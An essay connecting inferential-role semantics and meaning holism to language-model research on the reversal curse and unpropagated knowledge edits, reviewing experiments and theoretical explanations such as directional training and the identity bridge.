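# The reversal curse, unpropagated knowledge edits and the integration of inferential roles in language models

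## What an inferential role is and where a language model could keep one

A language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly producing a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. These models can recite many facts, but sometimes only in one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models of the time, after training on a sentence of the form "A is B", could not answer the question whose answer is "B is A". This failure is now usually called the reversal curse. A second failure follows a knowledge edit, a deliberate change to a model meant to replace or add one fact. The edited model gives the new fact when asked for it directly, but often still gives consequences of the old one. The other facts that should change along with the edited one are called the edit's ripple effect.

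Philosophers of language have their own reason to study these failures. Role-based accounts of meaning, also known as conceptual role semantics or inferentialism, hold that an expression gets its meaning wholly or partly from the inferences people draw with it. If so, a speaker who draws only some of those inferences may have only part of the meaning, or perhaps none of it. Whether something similar is true of a language model depends first on how the model stores facts.

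### Weights and context

Language models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths, called weights, make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. A training procedure adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody writes the network's rules by hand.

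For a model of text, a mistake is a bad guess about the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point in a training text the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The procedure then shifts the weights a little so that the token that did come next would have had a higher probability. In symbols, for a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training lowers the sum over t of

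−log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for all the parameters together. Nothing in this formula mentions facts or truth. A model that has met the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" often enough will simply give "space" a high probability after the first seven words.

Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further on a smaller set of texts, changing the same weights. It is convenient for experiments because a researcher can invent a person, train the model on one sentence about that person, and see what else the model then outputs.

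After training, a model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. The context changes with each use, and includes the question, any documents the user has pasted in, and whatever the model has written so far. So a fact can reach an answer by two routes. If someone asks only who the first woman in space was, the answer has to come from the weights. If a paragraph about Tereshkova appears above the question, the model can take the answer from there, and the weights stay the same afterwards. Developers use both routes to keep a model up to date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they continue to fine-tune the model and also connect it to databases of recent facts, whose entries then enter its context. A single answer can also use both routes, because many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a fact that the model draws from its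 weights in one step is in context for the next.

The difference matters a good deal for what follows, since the reversal curse is a failure with facts in weights. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 could turn "A is B" round perfectly well when the sentence stood in its context. (There is a trap in the vocabulary here. Engineers say "inference" for any running of a trained model. Logicians and philosophers mean the drawing of a conclusion from premises, and that is the sense at issue in an inferential role.)

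To test what facts a model's weights hold, researchers usually write each fact in the form (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the subject is Paris, the relation is "is located in" and the object is France. The tester gives the model "Paris is located in", or a paraphrase such as "Paris is situated in", and checks how the model completes it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) does the same with "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which the model completes with "Seattle". *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) counts a model as storing a fact when it can predict the object from a prompt that supplies the subject and the relation.

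This is a sensible working test, but it only measures p_θ(o | s, r), the probability of the object given the subject and relation. A high value doesn't show that the model also assigns a high probability to the subject given the object and the inverse relation. A model can pass by completing "Paris is located in" without being tested on "France contains". The inverse question may also have many right answers, as it does here, where Lyon would also be correct. A clean test of reversal therefore needs a relation that picks out a single thing in each direction, such as the "was" between Tereshkova's name and the description "the first woman in space".

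All such tests also call for caution because models learn to predict what people would write, which is not always true. Berglund and colleagues concede, too, that a model might in some sense have drawn a conclusion and still not print it. Saying that a model "accepts" a claim is therefore shorthand for saying that its outputs agree with the claim over a fair range of prompts.

### One sentence and what follows from it

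The inferential role of an expression is the pattern of inferences to and from sentences containing it that a thinker is disposed to make or, on another reading, entitled to make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* illustrates the idea with "brother". Grasping the word means being ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". Strictly speaking, a word has an inferential role only indirectly, through its consistent contribution to the sentences in which it occurs, because only sentences can be premises or conclusions.

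Take someone who accepts "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space". That person should also accept the following:

- The first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova.
- A woman has been in space.
- No woman went into space before Tereshkova.

The sentence can also be inferred from others. Someone who learns that Tereshkova orbited the Earth in June 1963, and that no woman had been in space before then, may conclude that she was the first woman in space.

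The three consequences depend on different parts of the sentence. The reversal depends on "was", which here expresses identity, and identity is symmetric, so if a = b, then b = a. Dropping the name and the claim to priority leaves the consequence that a woman has been in space. The last consequence, that no woman went before Tereshkova, comes from "first". Suppose someone assents to the original sentence and agrees with these last two consequences, but can't say who the first woman in space was. A role is fragmentary when, as here, some connections that should be present or absent together are present while another is missing. But it isn't obvious which expression has the fragmentary role. If the same person can easily reverse other identities, the problem can hardly be a general failure to grasp "was". It seems to lie in what this person can do with this name or this description.

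How serious the gap is depends on whether inferential roles are read descriptively or normatively, which the definition leaves open. *Inferentialism* (Murzi and Steinberger, 2015) distinguishes the two readings. On the descriptive reading, a role consists of the inferences that speakers actually make, or are disposed to make or accept in various circumstances. On the normative reading, it consists of the inferences they ought to be disposed to make. The step from the description back to the name is therefore missing from the imagined person's role on the descriptive reading, while on the normative reading it is part of the role and the person fails to make it. A defender of the normative reading can say that the meaning is intact and the performance poor, but must then explain why the norm applies to this speaker, and there seems to be more to explain when the speaker is a program.

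The descriptive reading is hard to apply to programs because it has to specify the circumstances in which the disposition must show itself. Suppose a model fails to name the first woman in space when the question stands alone, but succeeds when the sentence about Tereshkova appears just above it. The weights are the same in both cases. They evidently give the model a general ability to reverse an identity it is reading, but don't enable it to answer this particular question without help. So there are two places to look for an inferential role in a language model: in what it does with sentences in its context, and in the links among the facts that training has left in its weights. The role of "was" could be complete in the first place but patchy in the second.

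### Two claims under one name

Chains of inference connect every word in a language with every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the example of a chain from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia". Constitutive holism is the thesis that the meaning of each expression depends on all, or nearly all, of these connections. Atomism holds that each word has its meaning independently of the rest, and molecularism that a word's meaning depends on a small group of others, as "kill" depends on "cause" and "die". A role-based account has to reject atomism, but Murzi and Steinberger point out that it doesn't have to accept holism, because it may count only some inferences as fixing meaning. For instance, "mother of", "father of" and "child of" might form a cluster whose meanings depend on one another but not on "koala".

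"Holism" also suggests a different idea, that a thinker's opinions are connected, so that a change in one changes others. Stich (1978) calls this inferential integration in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, and uses it to help distinguish beliefs from other states that carry information. In Stich's example, a linguist who believes that a certain rule of grammar holds, and who comes to believe that if it holds then Chomsky is seriously mistaken, will probably conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. An ordinary speaker may have the same rule stored and may also accept the conditional, but will conclude nothing about Chomsky, because the stored rule is available only to the machinery that processes speech. The degree of integration is the extent to which accepting or changing one claim changes what a system accepts about that claim's consequences. Integration is never complete in people,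 and Stich grants that nobody draws every inference that logic permits.

Integration also covers retraction. If historians discovered that another woman had flown in space before Tereshkova, a well-integrated thinker would stop believing that Tereshkova was the first woman in space, that the first woman in space was Tereshkova, and that no woman went before her. They would still believe that a woman has been in space. An edit to a model should likewise change the claims that the new fact contradicts and keep the rest.

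Constitutive holism is a claim about what fixes a meaning, whereas integration concerns what happens in a system when something in it changes. Constitutive holism could be true of a system that lacks integration. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare an ordinary phone book with a reverse phone book, which has the same listings in order of number. Suppose an office owns both. One clerk uses the ordinary book to answer "What is Ogden's number?", and another uses the reverse book to answer "Who has 545-3899?". Suppose also that constitutive holism is true of this office, so that what "Ogden" means there depends on every answer that either clerk would give. Ogden gets a new number, and the first clerk corrects the ordinary book. According to constitutive holism, this changes the meaning of "Ogden" and of every expression connected with it, including those in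 the reverse book. But the answers in the reverse book are all unchanged, so the second clerk still tells callers that the old number is Ogden's.

The opposite combination is also possible. Each label in a spreadsheet might get its meaning solely from the bank account an accountant has tied it to. The labels' meanings would then be atomistic, but a change to one balance would still update every total that depends on it.

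When holists say that a change in one meaning "leads to" changes in the others, they mean that the other changes follow logically from their thesis. The phrase also sounds like a description of a process spreading through the system, which helps explain why the two claims share a word. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, considers someone who accepts "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. If all of a sentence's inferential links help to fix its meaning, then the sentence this person rejects no longer means what the accepted one did, whether or not the person revises any other opinion about Bernini. Block also distinguishes semantic holism from a third doctrine, Quine's view that experience confirms or refutes our statements only as a body. Quine's view concerns evidence, and it has consequences for meaning only if one already identifies meaning with method of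 confirmation.

Language models have brought the word "holism" back into use. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, observe that these models rest on a holistic conception of word meaning, on which a word's meaning depends on its relations to the other words in the model. This is a constitutive claim. The relations are distributional, meaning that they concern which words occur in which contexts, and they need not be inferences. "Mother" and "father" occur in similar contexts, but being one does not imply being the other. A model could therefore be fully holistic in this sense and still fail to learn the reverse of a fact it was trained on, or to update the consequences of a fact that was edited.

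### What the failures might show

Two human cases suggest that a missing inference can be interpreted in very different ways. Elga and Rayo describe Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. When asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans and scratches his head. This is very nearly the reversal curse, yet it would be strange to conclude that Jack does not understand his own sentence. He has the information but can access it only for some purposes.

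The other case is Mrs. T, whom Stich describes in the 1983 chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. As a young woman, Mrs. T was deeply shocked by the assassination of President McKinley. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is. Nearly everyone Stich asked about the case judged that she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated.

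A model that completes "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in" and then cannot name the first woman in space might resemble either of them, depending largely on whether the missing reversal is an isolated gap in an otherwise working set of connections or one of a great many. The empirical question is whether failures to reverse a fact, or to carry an edit through to its consequences, show that a model's inferential roles are fragmentary. There is also a philosophical question about whether fragmentary roles would count against the model's words having meaning. Constitutive holism does not answer this second question by itself, because it implies that a system with different connections means something different by its words, not that its words mean nothing.

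## The reversal experiments and what they measured

To test whether a model has learned a fact in only one direction, an experimenter has to know in which direction the fact appeared in the training data. This is nearly impossible for facts about real people, because there is so much pre-training text and developers seldom publish it. Berglund and colleagues therefore invented the facts for their main experiment.

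### Three experiments

The researchers had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and paired them at random, intending each description to fit exactly one person. Thirty facts always appeared with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and thirty others with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. Another thirty facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts can be stated either way. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on all of these texts and questioned them in wordings that were not in the training texts.

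When the question followed the trained order, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right description for 50.0% of the name-first facts and the right name for 96.7% of the description-first facts. The first score is lower partly because answers had to match exactly, and a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. When the question reversed the trained order, the scores were 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively.

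A model could score zero even if training had made the correct name more probable, as long as the name was still not probable enough for the model to print it. So for the name-first facts, Berglund and colleagues also compared p_θ(n | d), the probability of the correct name n after the description d, with p_θ(n′ | d), the probability of a random name n′ from the same collection. They found no significant difference in any of the twelve fine-tuned models they tested, three of each size, and in eleven of them the random name was slightly more probable on average. This is stronger evidence than the zero score that the models had not learned the reverse, since a model that had learned it without printing it should have given the correct name a higher probability.

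Nothing the researchers tried made a difference:

- larger models, and models from a second family, Llama-1;
- other settings for the training procedure;
- many paraphrases of each fact;
- extra facts in both orders;
- a larger collection of 40,000 documents, on which the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse;
- prompt tuning, a method that leaves the model's own weights alone and trains a string of artificial inputs instead.

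By contrast, when the prompt contained three worked examples followed by the sentence, even the smallest model reversed at least 96% of the facts.

Berglund and colleagues also ran an experiment with instructions in place of facts. They trained Llama-1 models of three sizes on 1,100 instructions, written either as "Answer [question] with [answer]" or as "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of these, the training data also included the question with its answer, so that the models could learn to follow such instructions. The test used the remaining 100. Models trained on instructions with the question first got more than 80% right, while those trained with the answer first got less than 7%, which they attributed to chance.

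The best-known experiment involved no training. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child, it succeeded 33% of the time. For instance, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

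### Two independent findings

Two other groups found the effect in the same year by quite different methods. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examined pre-trained models of up to 52 billion parameters without fine-tuning them. It used influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters, and so its outputs, would change if one more text were added to the training set. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", the most influential training texts consistently mentioned the office before the name.

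The researchers then wrote texts about an imaginary republic, to see which of them would make a model more likely to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Various rewordings of the sentence were influential as long as the name came last. With the name first, the influence dropped, and deleting the words about the presidency did not change it further. Evidently the remaining influence came from the name alone. Order also mattered in translation. In one example, English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on a new translation from English to Mandarin. With the Mandarin first, the same sentences had an influence of 0.030, not much above the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

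Such estimates describe the effect of small changes around a model's finished weights. Grosse and colleagues accept that a model might learn to generalise across word orders through some larger reorganisation during training, which their method would miss. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch and so observed whole training runs. Their texts were biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each gave the person's name first, then the date and city of birth, the university, the subject studied, the employer and the employer's city.

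The models also practised the inverse task. For half of the people, training included questions that described the person and answers that gave the name. Test accuracy on the other half was near zero, even when the question gave all six facts and asked only for a first name, one of just 400 in the data. Accuracy did not improve with bigger models or with as many as five million people. It improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some of the facts came before the name. Because these models practised on 50,000 people, the result answers a possible objection to the experiment with invented celebrities, that thirty facts in both orders were too few to teach a model the pattern.

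Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. This difference has little to do with inference, since no sentence of a novel follows logically from the one after it. Few human readers could do any better, and people generally find memorised sequences, such as the alphabet, harder to recall backwards. Berglund and colleagues mention research on this effect, but they know of no human effect as stark as the complete failure they found with the invented celebrities.

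### When "B is A" follows from "A is B"

A sentence of the form "A is B" can state an identity or a predication. The sentence about Tereshkova states an identity, so its reverse follows. "Tom is a man" is a predication, which places Tom in a class and which logicians write as F(t). Its reverse, "A man is Tom", is true if it means that some man is Tom, but it doesn't make "Tom" a better answer to "Who is a man?" than any other man's name. If training on "Tom is a man" made a model much more likely to continue "A man is" with "Tom", the model would have learned something wrong.

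*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) calls this kind of mistake over-reversal and defines the task to exclude it. If A stands in the relation R to B, the valid reverse is that B stands in the inverse relation, R⁻¹, to A. For example, if Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise, then Tom Cruise is a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Because a parent may have several children, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 each question about a parent ten times and counted it as a success if any answer named the celebrity.

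The sentences about invented celebrities meet this standard because each description was supposed to fit only one person, which makes the sentences identities. The instructions "Answer this question with *Charlotte's Web*" and "Answer with *Charlotte's Web* when you see this question" differ only in word order, so getting from one to the other requires neither the symmetry of identity nor any other inference beyond understanding the sentence. Yet the models failed here too, and the influence of translated sentences dropped in the same way when their order changed. Although the logical form varied across these cases, the words that the model had to produce always came before their cue in the training text.

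In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can draw the inference when word order is not an obstacle. They trained small models from scratch on texts about invented families. For most families, the texts included both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For the test families, they included only the sentence with "father". Answering "Who is the son of A?" then requires an inference from "father" to "son" (which the dataset treats as inverses), but B still comes after A, as in training. With a suitable amount of training text, the models answered more than 95% of these questions correctly. They did much worse when the question reversed the order of the two names.

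The result has limits, as accuracy on the "son" questions fell below 5% when the number of training families grew to 200,000. This was probably because the models could no longer memorise the individual facts. But it still shows that a model can have the inference from "father" to "son" and fail a reversal test. This makes some difference to the theory of inferential roles, because a speaker who never makes that inference has a defective role for "father", whereas the models in this experiment do make it but cannot get from one particular name back to another. Their failure is closer to that of Elga and Rayo's Jack, who cannot come up with the name of the person in apartment 23-H.

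### What the celebrity test leaves open

The test on celebrities' parents is the easiest to explain but provides the weakest evidence. Berglund and colleagues call conclusions from it tentative. They didn't know which sentences were in GPT-4's pre-training data. Texts about Tom Cruise sometimes mention his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but texts that name her before her son are presumably rarer. If GPT-4 was never trained on a sentence in that order, its failure is the reversal curse. If it was trained on a few but didn't retain them, it failed only to learn a rare fact. Its successes are just as hard to interpret, because the training data may have included those facts in both orders.

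The two percentages also have different bases. GPT-4 got 79% on the first question, but the second was asked only about the pairs it had got right. Its score from child to parent on those pairs is 100% by construction, and the test excluded any pair it could answer only from parent to child. The gap is partly a product of this selection. OpenAI might also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training showed a gap in the same direction. The wording of the prompt seems to matter too, and Berglund and colleagues warn that a slight change might raise the scores.

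Fame also affects the results. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, studied parents and children from Wikidata, a public database, with four open models of seven or eight billion parameters. When the child was the notable person, the models did better with sentences that ran from child to parent. When the parent was the notable one, they did better with sentences that ran from parent to child. So asking for a parent is not easier in itself. A model seems to do best when it starts from the person people write about, as the reversal curse would predict if texts usually begin with their subject. But fame and word order are correlated in such data, so a test on real celebrities can't separate their effects.

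### Recall and recognition

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open chat models on the invented celebrities. They tested the models with open questions, which require the model to produce the missing term, and multiple-choice questions, which include it among the options. They scored open answers by how many words of the correct answer the response contained, and multiple-choice answers by the percentage correct. Each multiple-choice question had four options, so chance was 25%. The ranges cover the six models.

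| Order in training | Term in the question | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92–97 | 65–75 |
| Name first | Description | 0–4 | 65–78 |
| Description first | Description | 85–94 | 22–31 |
| Description first | Name | 5–11 | 24–28 |

The models showed the reversal curse on open questions. On multiple-choice questions, the curse seems to vanish for facts that put the name first. Models that had read "Daphne Barrington is the director of …" could pick out Barrington from the description about as well as they could pick out the description from her name. But when the description came first in training, even a model that could answer an open question about who composed "Abyssal Melodies" did no better than chance at choosing Uriah Hawthorne from four options.

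Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' habit of starting from names. When told to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models usually wrote one with a name as its subject, even if the question supplied only a description. This works for name-first facts, because the model can recall the description from the name and compare it with the question, but it fails for description-first facts, because the model can't recall the description from the name. In one printed example, the model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another of the four people on the list, had composed "Abyssal Melodies", and chose him.

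Lin and colleagues conclude that models can understand the equivalence of A and B, and that the reversal curse is more likely a weakness in backward recall. The first claim seems too generous. If a model chooses Barrington by going through the names and recalling what it learned about each, it has used the fact only in the trained direction. It need not have concluded that the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington. Lin and colleagues also consider an even more deflationary explanation, that the models simply pick the option that appeared with the question's words in training. But that would predict success on the description-first facts too, since the right name and description appeared together just as often in those.

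Seo and Lim measured how much direction matters when everything else stays the same. They paired each of 512 parents with a list of 64 candidate names that included the recorded child, and scored the candidates in two ways. The parent-to-child score was the probability of the candidate's name after "[parent]'s child is", corrected for names that are common anyway. The child-to-parent score was the probability of the parent's name after "[candidate]'s parent is". Averaged over four models, the highest-scoring candidate was a true child for 73% of the parents with parent-to-child scores and 88% with child-to-parent scores. With lists of similar-looking names, the figures were 56% and 71%. In most of these pairs the child was the notable one, so the models had learned the child-to-parent direction better.

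This casts some light on the probability test with the invented celebrities. There, too, the correct name competed with a wrong one, so the models only had to prefer it, and they did not have to come up with it unaided. But the comparison ran from description to name, against the trained order, and they showed no preference. So the contrast between recall and recognition isn't quite the right one. A model recognises a reversed fact reliably when the test lets it work in the direction it learned. (The 73% in the other direction doesn't contradict this, since real facts may well have reached the models in both orders.)

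Recognition is also easier than recall when no reversal is involved. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to tell the right cure from a wrong one before they could name it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure collapsed, while their ability to recognise it declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level. The question in this example goes from disease to cure, as the training sentences do. A model can therefore recognise an answer it cannot name for any fact it has learned weakly, in either direction. Recognition above chance is some evidence that the two terms are linked in the weights, but poor evidence that the model has drawn the reverse conclusion.

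### Newer models

In early 2026, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested thirteen models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*). For each fact they wrote direct questions, whose answer is the term that comes later in the article, and reverse questions, whose answer is the term that comes first. They excluded any fact whose questions had more than one right answer. To separate forgetting from failure to retrieve, they first checked whether a model could supply the later term when given the article up to that term. If it could, they counted the fact as encoded.

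Without writing out intermediate steps, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions about encoded facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. With multiple-choice questions the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the thirteen models did better in reverse. Letting GPT-5 reason before answering cut the gap between its direct and reverse scores from nine points to two.

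Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. The multiple-choice results can't establish this because, as with the earlier ones, a model can check each option in the direction it knows. Thinking may sometimes help in a similar way. Allen-Zhu and Li had already noticed that GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one if it wrote out its steps. It wrote down the number of the given verse, subtracted one, and recited the verse with that number, none of which required recalling an association in reverse. Calderon and colleagues believe thinking mainly helps a model find an answer it has stored. This is plausible, since their facts need no chain of reasoning, but even if true, it would not show that the stored link runs both ways.

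A fact in Wikipedia usually appears in other texts too, some of which will state it the other way round, and a model that has read both versions doesn't need to reverse either. So GPT-5's 74% also doesn't mean that it can reverse three-quarters of what it reads. This overlap probably explains much of why GPT-5 shows only a small gap while models failed completely with invented celebrities. For people who want answers from a strong current model, the reversal curse is now a modest handicap, and a slight one if the model is allowed to think first. But the failure returns when researchers control the training facts. Seo and Lim's small models named a correct child less than 3% of the time in runs whose training data included sentences from child to parent but no answers from parent to child.

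## Why learning a fact in one direction leaves the other direction unlearned

A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. In the training sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the name comes first, so the model learns to predict the name with nothing before it and the description from the name. If A is the name and B the description, training on "A is B" raises p(B | A), but the training objective has no term for p(A | B). *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) proposed this explanation within months of the first experiments. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* describes the training signal as "intrinsically directional".

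This can't be the whole explanation. Training never requires a new paraphrase either, yet the models fine-tuned on invented celebrities could answer questions in wordings they had not seen. We still need to explain why they generalise to new wordings but not to the reverse direction.

### The step that Bayes' rule requires

Imagine someone reading short articles about film-makers. One article in a hundred is about Barrington, so for the next article p(A) = 0.01. The reader has no idea who directed "A Journey Through Time", and gives the same probability, 0.001, to finding the description B in an article about Barrington and in an article about anybody else. Finding B would then be no evidence either way, and p(A | B) is also 0.01. Now the reader learns that Barrington directed the film. This raises p(B | A) to 0.9, while p(B | not A) stays at 0.001. By Bayes' rule,

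p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / [p(B | A) p(A) + p(B | not A) p(not A)]
= (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99)
≈ 0.90.

A coherent reasoner thus raises its probability for the reverse answer from 0.01 to about 0.90 without further training. A model that computes the reverse answer with separate parameters can learn to assign 0.9 in the forward direction while its probability for the reverse answer stays near 0.01.

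*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in general terms. For any two items, p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) equals p(x₂) p(x₁ | x₂), but training fits only the first product, and a model can estimate that one accurately while estimating the second badly. The paper also reports fine-tuning Mistral 7B, an open model, on Wikipedia passages. The model then correctly answered 21% of questions that followed the order of the text and 5.2% of those that reversed it. The reverse score was about the same as when fine-tuning began, as this explanation would suggest.

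A model that fails in this way does not violate the laws of probability, though. Its p(A | B) is the probability that the name comes next in a text that starts with the description. Bayes' rule, applied to the model's probabilities for texts, instead gives the probability that a text started with the name, given that the description followed. In a collection of texts where names always come first, this second probability could be 0.90, while the texts would not determine the first. The model is incoherent only if we interpret its outputs as degrees of belief about who directed the film.

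A researcher can find the reverse answer from the model's probabilities by multiplying, for each candidate name, the probability of the name by the probability of the description after it, then choosing the name with the largest product. Seo and Lim did much the same when they scored candidate children by the probability of the parent's name after the child's. So the weights hold the information needed for the reverse answer, but the model lacks a way of using it when the description comes first.

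### Separate weights for the two directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token starts as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes through layers that combine it with information from earlier tokens, a step called attention. The network then gives every token in the vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied how training changes these scores in two very simple models.

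In the simpler of the two models, the input is one token x, and the score of y as the next token is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a square matrix of weights. Suppose each token's embedding has a 1 in its own unique position and 0 everywhere else. Then the score of y after x is the entry in row x and column y, and the score of x after y is the entry in row y and column x. Training on "x y" raises the first entry and does not change the second. The two entries are independent, like the ordinary and reverse phone books in Elga and Rayo's example.

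A model can fail to learn the reverse of a fact even when it sees other facts in both orders. In the proof, every pair but one appears in both orders in the training data. If the embeddings have enough dimensions, the training error can become arbitrarily small while the error on the missing reverse stays above a fixed level. For a one-layer transformer, Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove that the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never rises above 1/M in the other, where M is the size of the vocabulary, which is no better than random guessing.

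These proofs rest on strong assumptions, such as one token for each entity, sentences of three tokens, and embeddings that barely overlap. The researchers therefore trained transformers of 12 to 48 layers as well. In the main experiment, a 24-layer model learned 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. The probability of the 60 missing reverses stayed at its starting level or fell, and the corresponding scores were close to zero. But the datasets were tiny, with at most 850 training sentences, and a model may need many more examples before a general rule becomes useful.

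Transformers of this kind, too, could learn to reverse a statement in their context. They can copy a name that is already there, so they don't need a separate weight for every pair of names.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues extend the argument to chains of facts. If a one-layer model learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate sentences, then under similar assumptions the probability it assigns to C, given A and a request for the indirect link, also stays at or below 1/M. To reach C, the model has to write down B first. In another experiment, the three terms of each chain shared a token, as in A7, B7 and C7, and the model could infer the last term directly from the first. The failures therefore depend on entities having nothing in common inside the network, which suggests that the right kind of shared structure might remove them.

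### The identity bridge

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds such a structure and explains more exactly why ordinary training doesn't produce it. The model is again a one-layer transformer. It receives an entity and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and has to produce another entity. Attention is fixed at one half for each, so the model adds the scores the two words contribute. A single matrix W, the product of two trained matrices, holds all the scores.

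Many different matrices would give correct answers to the training questions. Ma and colleagues use an earlier result to identify the one that training tends towards. Ignoring overall scale, it has the smallest nuclear norm of all the matrices that score each right answer above every wrong one by a set margin. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. It tends to be small when the matrix's rows are similar to one another.

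The part of W that concerns entities has four blocks. The theorem states that when the training data consist only of forward facts, from wives to husbands, the block that scores husbands for a given wife has positive numbers on its diagonal, where the real couples are, and the block that scores wives for a given husband is zero. When asked for Bob's wife, the model therefore gives all the wives the same score. Besides never requiring the reverse direction, training favours zero in that block because any other values would make the norm larger.

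A toy version with one couple shows how this works. Let the scores be as follows.

| | Cue "Alice" | Cue "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "Alice" | h | g |
| Score for "Bob" | 1 | h |

The entry for the forward fact must be 1, g is the entry for the reverse fact, and h is the entry that links each name to itself. If the training data contain only forward facts, h is 0 and the nuclear norm is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g = 0. If the training data also require each name to lead to itself, h is 1. The norm is then √5, or about 2.24, if g = 0, but only 2 if g = 1, because the two rows are the same. The matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that stores the forward fact and the two identities therefore also stores the reverse fact.

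Ma and colleagues' remedy is to add sentences of the form "A is A", which they call an identity bridge. They prove that the one-layer model then answers every reverse question correctly. Alice and Bob both now score well when the cue is "Bob", so the model has to use the relation word to choose between them. The researchers make this easier by setting the embedding of the reverse relation to the exact negative of the forward one. They justify this by the way relations tend to appear as directions in learned embeddings, but it means that the model starts out with "wife" as the opposite of "husband" and only has to find which person is the wife.

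For a test on a real language model, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on 100 invented couples. The plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. What did work was a set of three questions with their answers:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (Six copies.)
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

The model then correctly answered nearly 50% of questions such as "The wife of Bob is?", compared with about 0% after training on the forward facts alone. Results for parents and children were similar.

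The answer to the second question is true whoever Alice's husband is, so it adds no fact about the couple. But combined with the answer to the first, it implies that Bob's wife is Alice, because "Bob" can replace "Alice's husband". A model that answers correctly has in effect made this substitution between two separate training examples. This is a real inference, and encouraging evidence that models can connect facts in their weights. However, every couple in the test had its own version of the second question, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn from some couples how to reverse the facts about others.

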